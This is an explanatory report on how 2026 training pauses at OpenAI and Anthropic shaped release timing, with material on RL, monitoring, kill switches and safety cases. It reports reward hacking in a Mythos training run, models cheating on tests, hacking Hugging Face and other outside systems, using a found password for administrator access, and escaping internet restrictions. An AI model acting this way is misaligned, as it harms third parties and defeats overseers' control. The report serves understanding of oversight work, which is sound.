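# How pauses in large reinforcement-learning runs affect the timing and capability of released AI models

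## From a training run to a public release

Developers of large AI models spend many months training and testing each one before they release it, often to a few organisations first. In 2026, two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each stopped or postponed some training for safety reasons. If a developer stops its largest reinforcement-learning run for two weeks, do users get a weaker model, a later one, or neither?

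A two-week pause in a reinforcement-learning run gives users a weaker model if the developer keeps its release date and ships whatever it has trained by then. It delays the model if the developer insists on finishing the planned training. Users notice nothing if safety testing would have filled those two weeks anyway, or if the run was for a model planned for a later release. To tell these cases apart, you need to know something about how a model gets from its first training to the public.

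OpenAI's best public model in the summer of 2026 was GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 September the company released GPT-6 Astra, and it also uses the name Astra for planned later versions. Anthropic's most capable class is Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, the same underlying model is offered as Claude Mythos to trusted organisations and as Claude Fable, with extra safeguards, to the general public. Opus is a separate Anthropic class that is cheaper and somewhat less capable.

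### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. The model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, which gives it broad knowledge but little skill at completing long tasks. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure made under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. Those totals cover all of Astra's training, though pretraining presumably accounts for most of them.

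Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. An RL run is one continuous job of this kind on one model, with a planned amount of compute, and it repeats a short cycle. First, the current model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at a task set inside an environment, which is a self-contained setting such as a copy of a software project with one feature missing. Each rollout has its own copy of the project and may involve a long series of reasoning steps, edits and test runs. A program, or a second model acting as a judge, then scores every rollout, for instance by checking whether the new feature works. Finally, the training software slightly shifts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the high-scoring attempts more probable. The next cycle starts from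 the updated model.

Developers keep their exact recipes private, but one common published version weights each rollout by its score minus the average score for the task. Suppose the model makes eight rollouts, of which two succeed and score 1 and six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25, so the update makes each success more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each failure less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A large run therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time, as well as computers to run them on.

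Producing rollouts uses much of an RL run's compute. It also makes RL riskier to operate than pretraining, because an RL run that teaches a model to write software has large numbers of agents executing code on the developer's own machines. A security failure can therefore force a company to stop RL while pretraining, which involves no such agents, continues.

Leading AI companies spend heavily on RL because they are betting that it will teach models general habits of problem-solving, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. They expect a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different environments to learn, for example, how to keep going for weeks despite errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, says more modestly that RL teaches models to refine their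 thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Coding suits RL especially well because a thousand agents can work on identical copies of one software project at the same time, and a test can determine which of them succeeded. Dwarkesh thinks models have been slower to learn to operate ordinary websites than to program partly because a thousand agents cannot all try the same checkout page on Amazon.

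Dwarkesh doubts that the bet will work everywhere, since nobody can replay an election or the founding of a company thousands of times. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pretraining, RL and alignment work together. The two scores don't settle the matter because they don't show how much of the improvement came from RL.

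### Checkpoints, tests and release

During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Training can resume from a checkpoint, and the developer can also turn one into a product, so a pause need not waste the work already done.

Checkpoints also let developers recover when RL goes wrong partway through. Fortune (2026) describes the usual failure, reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its trainers did not intend, such as by cheating on a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from February 2026, during the RL run for Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. Staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint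 from before the habit had formed, and changed the environments so that the model would not learn it again. A rollback like this wastes compute as well as time, whereas a pause without a rollback mainly delays the run, and the developer may be able to use the idle computers for other work.

The developer next evaluates the model's capabilities and tests it for dangerous abilities and for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. It uses the results to apply its safety framework, a published set of rules that links a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger safeguards at that level during development as well as before release. Astra models had to pass alignment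 tests before OpenAI's own staff could use them. According to the OpenAI system card, there was then a period of restricted use before the models were used more widely inside the company.

The stages overlap. OpenAI was still training Astra, at least in part, while it assessed the model's dangers and less than a month before the model went on sale. The OpenAI disclosure gives 6 August as the latest collection date for Astra's training data, so some training must have taken place on or after that day. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might be Critical.

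Release usually happens in steps too. Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers due to follow within days. Mythos took much longer. On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft announcement in which Anthropic said training was complete. Mythos Preview reached a small group of organisations in early April, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded version of an updated model, became available to the general public on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

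### Several releases from one base model

Pretraining is so expensive that developers reuse its result. They can put one pretrained base through further RL, release the outcome as a new version, and repeat the process. OpenAI's disclosure for Astra reflects this practice. It describes Astra as a new model, not a modification of an earlier one, and applies the same account of the training data to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Some new products need no further training. On 29 September, OpenAI added a description of dots to Astra's system card. Dots are always-on agents that run on the Astra model already released.

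A company's largest current run may have nothing to do with its next release. OpenAI, for example, wrote that it had held back certain larger RL runs "for future versions of Astra", and that it restarted the large one on 28 August. The first version of Astra came out six days later, so any setback from the hold on that run affected a later version.

### Available capability and the internal-external gap

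Available capability is the performance of the best model that outside users can use on a given date. It depends on who the user is and what they want to do. From June, trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, while everyone else had Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that send queries on certain topics, including cybersecurity, to the weaker Opus 4.8. For those queries, Fable 5 users had only the capability of Opus 4.8.

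Published scores can mislead for the same reason. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. The version OpenAI sells refuses to write even a demonstration attack.

The internal-external gap is the difference, in time or in score, between a developer's best internal model and its best available one. For the first Mythos generation, the gap in time was at least 75 days, from the leak in late March to the release of Fable 5. This figure is rough because training had finished by the time of the leak, possibly earlier, and Fable 5 was an update.

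A report that Anthropic published in August on the risks of its models provides an example of a gap in score. The company was making heavy internal use of an unreleased "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), gives the results of a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, a gap of 12.5 points. The gap was probably wider for the public, because Fable 5 gives deliberately degraded answers to questions about building advanced AI. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the same test, more than its successor, which is a reason for caution about the exact size of the gap.

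A gap like this does not prove there was a delay. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

### Five events that go by the name of "pause"

News reports use the word "pause" for at least five different things. Four are training pauses or something similar, and they affect different models. The fifth is a release hold, a decision to fully or partly withhold a trained model from outside users, which does not require interrupting training.

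A developer can pause a run midway. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Pausing work on such models can delay or weaken the next release unless the schedule has room to absorb the lost time. A developer can also switch off only the riskier environments and continue the run on the rest.

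A developer can also decline to start a planned run. This sets back whichever release would have used the run, often a later one. Outsiders may struggle to tell this from a run stopped midway. On 18 August OpenAI described its "largest planned frontier RL run" as on hold, which suggests that it had not begun. Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that it had "restarted" a large run that it had "previously paused".

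Suspending the internal use of a model affects releases less directly. After its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. Rollouts and many safety tests run models in this way, so the suspension could delay the next release. A narrower restriction can avoid that delay. Anthropic announced in November that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Such a rule slows only later models.

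Postponing pretraining takes the longest to affect releases. In the same month, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the change did not affect the models already on sale. The company can keep improving its existing base model and releasing new versions of it, so users would notice the delay, if at all, only when the next generation would otherwise have appeared. An online discussion, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), called the decision a pause, although by the company's account pretraining had not yet begun. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the word for something much larger in the essay announcing the postponement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which rejects "stopping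 or pausing AI development" as infeasible and undesirable.

A release hold affects the next release immediately, because it keeps an existing model from users. Reports often fail to distinguish this from a halt in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) referred to the release in its headline, then described a pause in the model's development that could delay any future release. Both descriptions were partly right, since OpenAI later confirmed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and of its release. Meanwhile, smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, as Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August. Between the July incident and the end of August, OpenAI had stopped a run, kept a larger one on hold, suspended some internal use and held back a release, so the effect of the two-week training pause cannot be determined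 from Astra's release date alone.

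## The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models twice in 2026, first in the summer and again in late September. Anthropic paused some training over the summer and, in the autumn, postponed pretraining for its next model. Almost everything outsiders know about these decisions comes from the two companies, sometimes only through press reports of what they wrote. OpenAI gave exact dates for its two main restarts, 28 August and 1 October, but outsiders have to infer when its pauses began.

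### OpenAI's summer pauses

The July break-in at Hugging Face, which set off OpenAI's first pause, happened during a security evaluation, not a training run. OpenAI said the models were trying to cheat on the test, and Fortune reported that they also got into four other services. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some of Astra's training. RL rollouts run code in much the same way as the evaluation did, so the company had reason to distrust its training setup too.

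OpenAI first suspended internal use of frontier models with code or internet tools. It restored a restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly", as it wrote on 18 August, and then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. Some resumed under new controls while others needed further changes, so the suspension has no single end date. After its 7 August finding about Astra's cyber capabilities, the company applied its strictest security rules to every job involving Astra. A significant number of jobs were still waiting on 18 August, and safety and alignment research had priority.

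The two-week pause in RL was a separate measure that applied to the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the pause had covered some training for Astra, which went on sale two days later. Staff used the time to isolate the research environments better, attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and monitor more jobs.

OpenAI did not say when those two weeks began or ended. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026), an Associated Press story, dates the company's first halt to July. If that halt was the RL pause, it was over by 14 August, which fits OpenAI's description of it on 18 August as finished. Some training of Astra took place on or after 6 August, either because the pause had ended or because it did not cover all training.

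OpenAI held back its largest RL run for longer, until 28 August. The company explained on 1 September that the larger runs on hold were for future versions of Astra, although readers of its 18 August announcement could reasonably have expected the hold to delay or weaken its next model. Any training time the first version lost was due to the two-week pause and to the Astra jobs that were waiting for more secure environments.

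The length of the hold is uncertain. If it began in July, at the same time as the two-week pause, it lasted at least four weeks. But it is unclear from OpenAI's descriptions whether the run had started when the hold began. If it had not, the time lost should be counted from the planned start date, which could have been well into August.

OpenAI attributed its slowdown to the Hugging Face incident, early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities and the speed of its own research. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), a news article on the congressman's website, reported on 10 August that OpenAI had halted some "internal activities" with a new model because of the cyber threat it might pose. Some of August's delay would probably have happened even without a break-in, because a model as capable as Astra required stricter security.

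OpenAI described in general terms its conditions for restarting the large run. It wanted to study model behaviour in smaller runs, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run once new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. This delay is unlikely to have affected the September release, but such experiments can shape later models.

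When training resumed, OpenAI began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of RL on its most capable models, including by making the models that assign rewards better at detecting unsafe behaviour. It also required monitoring for all RL that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. Such monitoring can slow a run after a pause is over. If a run had to divide a fixed amount of computing between rollouts and monitoring, a 20% overhead would mean about a sixth fewer rollouts than without monitoring. The actual loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI had already concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and could have added computers.

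thezvi credited OpenAI with pausing the internal deployment of a model that summer while it built new safeguards. Unlike the pauses in training, this decision restricted what staff could do with an existing model.

### Anthropic's summer pause

The incidents Anthropic reported in late July also arose in evaluations. During security tests, Claude models took unauthorised actions against real outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic found three such incidents in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI again pauses frontier model training", 2026).

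Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks and paused its higher-risk RL environments. In Qianlong's slightly different account, the company froze the configuration of some RL environments and suspended non-essential training. The difference matters because a model can keep training in an environment whose configuration is frozen. In both accounts, Anthropic distinguished between environments by risk and did not stop all RL.

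It also moved around 150 product engineers to the security, reliability and privacy teams, Axios reported, while pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features. These moves could cause delays unrelated to RL. A feature can arrive late even though its model is ready, and a later generation of models can be delayed because the people who would have prepared its pretraining were doing other work.

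Each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its usual work. It is less clear whether the same criteria determined when training could restart. The dates of the pause are approximate. It followed the incidents reported in late July, and Axios wrote about it on 1 September, so it must have overlapped with at least part of OpenAI's pause.

A pause in training "unreleased models" does not necessarily delay a product. If it mainly interrupted work on exploratory models such as Model 2, it would affect customers only indirectly, by delaying research.

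Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the changes "a good first step" but told Fortune that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. If Adler is right, more pauses are likely, because the problem that caused a pause will remain unless the company uses the time to fix it.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's next incident, on 20 September, did happen in training. A research model gained limited internet access during a task it was supposed to do offline. The run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

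Reports give different dates for the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, probably a mistake for the 20th. Business Standard and IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* both give 20 September in their accounts of OpenAI's report.

Accounts also disagree about when the wider pause began. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written news summary, dates the entire halt from 20 September. But Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. The Associated Press put the wider decision on Friday 25 September, the day OpenAI published its report. Most likely, one run stopped on or about 20 September and the others on or about 25 September. Training resumed on 1 October, so the wider pause lasted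 about six days, or at most eleven if OpenAI paused the other runs immediately after the incident and announced it later.

In its report, OpenAI said it paused training because the incident of 20 September had shown that the model could reach the live internet. OpenAI said its case for the safety of the run had assumed the model could not. The cause is also easy to misread, because a few hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. The headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* could lead readers to connect the two.

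The September pause was broader than the two-week one in the summer. It covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for OpenAI's most capable models. This wording leaves it unclear whether pretraining stopped. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference (running a model), then all training stopped, including pretraining. If it applies to the whole list, pretraining could have continued, because a model does not use tools while it learns to predict text. Reports of the restart slightly favour the second reading. NDTV reported that RL training and the internal use of models resumed on 1 October, and did not mention pretraining.

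According to Qianlong, the pause applied to internal development, while ChatGPT and the service for outside software developers ran as normal. If the large RL run that had restarted on 28 August was still going when the pause began, it presumably stopped again after only four weeks.

OpenAI abandoned training of the model in the incident. "We will not resume training this particular model," the company wrote, although the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. It planned a new run with additional alignment measures, Qianlong reported. The company therefore did not give up the larger project, and how much training progress it lost depends on where the new run begins. Starting from a recent checkpoint would lose little of the RL done so far, while starting from the pretrained base would lose all of it. Because this was a research model, the loss may not have directly affected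 any planned product.

OpenAI had promised to continue the wider pause until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it did this by having teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and that it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The company also barred internet access during frontier training. Training on search tasks could continue under that ban, because a model can search a stored copy of the web, as the model in the September incident was supposed to do.

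Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have confirmed that the company met its conditions before it restarted training. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

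OpenAI may have needed to pause for only six days because it had already done much of the work in the summer, including adding the new monitoring and isolating risky jobs. It also considered the September incident less severe than its earlier ones. According to The Korea Herald, the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. Forecasts of its future releases should therefore allow for repeated interruptions.

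### Anthropic's postponed pretraining

Unlike the earlier pauses, Anthropic's autumn decision applied to a pretraining run that had not begun. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the next model's pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to gain time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The cause also differed, as Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

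The dates in that passage allow for delays of different lengths. A delay of exactly six weeks would last until January only if training was originally due to start on 20 November or later. If Anthropic had planned to start on 1 November, the delay would be at least two months. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company will extend the delay if progress on safety is unsatisfactory by January.

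In the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its share offering, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining of a new base model by over a month to better protect its weights against theft, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Tech Trenches treats this as the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November.

That is probably correct. Both statements concern pretraining for a new model, both cite the security of the weights, and six weeks is more than a month. The filing also came before the planned November start, which is consistent with Anthropic postponing that start. The two descriptions differ in that the quoted parts of the filing do not mention alignment. Anthropic may also have first moved pretraining from October to November and later moved it again to January, but Amodei was trying to show that the company had made a real sacrifice, so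 he would have had good reason to mention a longer total delay.

If the two are the same, Anthropic had decided by 26 October, five weeks before the essay, and never interrupted a run. The filing also makes the delay more credible. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining begins, but that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The blogger therefore accepts that Anthropic delayed something but doubts that six weeks matters very much.

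Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, raised a harder objection. Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks on their later training anyway. If so, the postponement would barely slow Anthropic down, and could even speed up the next few releases by freeing more computers for RL. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception. But the objection does not depend on deception, because Anthropic could be telling the truth about its schedule and still be making good use of the gap.

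Amodei considers the delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. How far Anthropic falls behind also depends on how much time its rivals lose. RogerDearnaley, another commenter, suggested that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount. The known dates make that plausible for OpenAI's large RL run, which lost about five weeks in all if the hold began in July and the September pause stopped the run again. However, a five-week RL delay is not equivalent to a six-week pretraining delay, which affects a model much further from release.

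thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is only partly persuaded by Amodei's account of Anthropic's sacrifices. He grants that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself, but thinks that at other times circumstances force its hand in ways that are hard to see. The evidence supports a modest conclusion about the pretraining delay. It very likely happened, and Anthropic gave a consistent security reason for it, but outsiders cannot tell how much progress the company gave up.

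### Other developers

In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured a test, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Meta does not appear to have announced a training pause in response. Google DeepMind, xAI and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to have announced one in 2026 either.

This silence is weak evidence that they trained without interruption. Outsiders cannot see when a run stops, and even OpenAI did not publicise its 1 October restart until 23 October. Comparing the companies' public statements may therefore make OpenAI and Anthropic look unusually slow only because they disclosed more than the others.

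### The cases compared

The table covers training pauses and postponements, and the suspension of internal model use after the July incident. It excludes release holds on finished models, such as OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September and Anthropic's earlier hold on Mythos.

| Developer and what stopped | What continued | Start and end | Stated reason | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
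| OpenAI: internal use of frontier models with code execution or internet tools | Customer products | July; resumed job by job, with some jobs still waiting on 18 August | Hugging Face incident | Each job meets new security rules |
| OpenAI: RL on models meant for deployment, including some Astra training | Other research and customer products | Probably July; lasted two weeks | Time to strengthen security and monitoring | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
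| OpenAI: largest RL run, for future versions of Astra | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Start uncertain; restarted 28 August | July incident and Astra's cyber capabilities | New safety and security requirements, with more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic: training of unreleased models and higher-risk RL environments | RL in lower-risk environments, at least in part | After late July; lasted several weeks | Unauthorised actions by Claude in security tests | Security criteria for reassigned teams; condition for training itself unclear |
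| OpenAI: one research model's RL run | Other runs, for about five days | About 20 September; permanent | Unauthorised internet access | None: OpenAI planned a new run |
| OpenAI: other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | ChatGPT and the developer service | About 25 September to 1 October | The same incident | Confirmed fix and further red-teaming |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Work on existing models | Planned for November; moved to January or later | Security of weights and alignment | Satisfactory progress on safety |

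## How developers decide to pause and restart

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026, they had few written rules to follow. OpenAI had a rule that could halt a model's development, but it did not apply until 7 August, when the company concluded that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. By then, OpenAI had already stopped some training because of the Hugging Face incident. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. Both companies improvised, and OpenAI has since turned much of what it improvised into standing rules.

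### Written rules on stopping training

Developers' safety frameworks mainly govern release. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the High level in any of them, OpenAI cannot release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Training may continue as long as the company keeps the model secure. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model.

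A model can reach Critical for cybersecurity in either of two ways. The first is to build working zero-day exploits of every severity, using tools but no human help, against many well-defended critical systems in actual use. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second is to plan a new kind of cyberattack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, when told only the broad goal.

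OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt has no minimum length. Development can resume once OpenAI has written the standard and judges that its safeguards reduce the risk enough, and no outside body has to agree. The company had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, eleven days after its finding about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

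Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for models that fall under the EU AI Act, does not replace these rules.

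Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause training powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. Axios reported that Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while others trained and deployed models without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

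This argument assumes that a developer loses its influence on safety when it falls behind. But Anthropic also claims to improve the industry by example, and thezvi points out that Amodei himself admits a company can do this from second place. The withdrawal also damaged Anthropic's reputation among safety advocates. In November, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe company, according to Tech Trenches. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organisers cited the February decision.

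Anthropic still makes a vaguer promise to stop. Amodei wrote in November that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", as quoted by WPXI. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. The promise sets no threshold for stopping, so it leaves Anthropic to determine whether it was wrong and to decide whether to stop.

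Under Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company would pause further deployment or development, including training, or add other protections if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. The September 2025 revision focuses on protecting model weights from theft and on safety reviews before release. It extends those reviews to large-scale internal use for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

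### From a trigger to a restart

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said by 30 July that the Hugging Face incident forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That was at least a week before the finding about Astra, so no capability threshold triggered the first pause. OpenAI said the pause fulfilled a general promise to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

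Misalignment was also a factor. Altman told a journalist that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The 2025 framework set no level of misalignment at which training had to stop, though if a High or Critical model tended to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI had to show that they would still work.

When OpenAI applied its written rule to Astra, it treated uncertainty about the model's capabilities as enough reason to act. The framework permits this because it covers models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical as well as those that already are.

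Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents in which models gained access to real computer systems. According to the filing for its share offering, an error left a test environment connected to the internet, and four models gained such access in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One early model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic then also suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations.

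A company that decides to pause must choose what to stop. OpenAI's rule refers to halting "further development", but some Astra training continued because it already met the company's strictest security requirements. Continuing that training complies with the rule only if those requirements amount to the Critical standard that OpenAI had to specify. The framework also directs the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such cases internally, to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours stopping individual jobs over stopping work on a whole model.

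Most of the work during OpenAI's pause was security engineering. OpenAI wrote that staff removed shared services that a model might exploit, reduced permanent access rights and improved the collection of security logs. Anthropic has used its autumn postponement partly to move employees to safety and security work. It had already transferred dozens of technical staff from RL, pretraining and inference, and is now moving more than 100 others, Rojas reports. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) ("Anthropic delays pretraining of its next AI model by at least six weeks") adds that the company is reviewing its RL environments and pretraining data. It has also begun to train and run its most sensitive models only on clusters with tightly restricted access.

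In August, OpenAI described the kinds of evidence it wanted before restarting its largest RL run, but did not say what results would be good enough. It moved towards a more formal test on 28 September, three days into its next pause, with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a detailed argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI called the safety-case standard aspirational.

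The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the proposed guidelines, under which developers should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set rates that would block the run. They should hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to disguise its intentions. They should also use checkpoints from the run to attack the environments that contain it, and keep tamper-proof records of the agents' activity.

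By November, OpenAI had made much of what it worked out during its pauses a condition for ordinary training. It required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to outside users.

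OpenAI also needed rules for stopping a run in an emergency. Under the monitoring system it announced in August, staff must pause a run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The September incident, in which staff had to stop a run by hand, exposed a weakness in this procedure. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reported that staff were unsure whether to stop the run.

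OpenAI's response, announced on 9 November, is a system called Control Room. Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. The model can produce output for at most 35 seconds after an order to stop. If Control Room fails, every job loses permission to run. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring system gives the order, so Control Room would not have resolved the staff's uncertainty in September.

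Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. It is less clear how this process applies to restarting a run. In its August announcement, OpenAI did not name anyone who would approve restarting the large run, and in November it wrote only that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Anthropic itself will judge whether it has made enough progress to start pretraining in January.

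The table shows how OpenAI's written rules developed.

| Step | Written before July 2026 | Improvised in the summer | Written by November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical capability, reached or forecast | Response to an incident and to signs of misalignment | An urgent alert that staff cannot dismiss within 30 minutes |
| What to stop | Further development of a Critical model | Selection of individual jobs and of the largest RL run | Any job without authorisation |
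| Work during the pause | Safeguards for a Critical model, with no detailed standard | New isolation and monitoring | No live internet access in frontier training; monitoring of tool use |
| Evidence for a restart | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Smaller runs, security tests and alignment evidence | An approved safety case for agentic research jobs |
| Sign-off | Advisory group, leadership and board committee | Not disclosed | Safety review at each stage; advisory group may take part |

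### Pressures on the decision

A developer can avoid much of the idle computer time a pause would cause by using the chips that produce RL rollouts to serve customers, pretrain models or run experiments. All of these jobs rely on much the same arithmetic. Switching can be slow, because the replacement job needs its own code and data, and a large pretraining job needs thousands of closely connected chips. At OpenAI, many replacement jobs also had to meet the new security rules.

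Amodei expects Anthropic's smaller research projects, which continue during the postponement, to recover "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to Rojas. Recovering time this way makes a pause less of a setback for the developer but also less effective as a restraint. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company that moves computing power away from capabilities research can later move it back and catch up quickly.

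The direct cost of OpenAI's response seems manageable. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Delayed research may have cost more, but OpenAI gave no figure.

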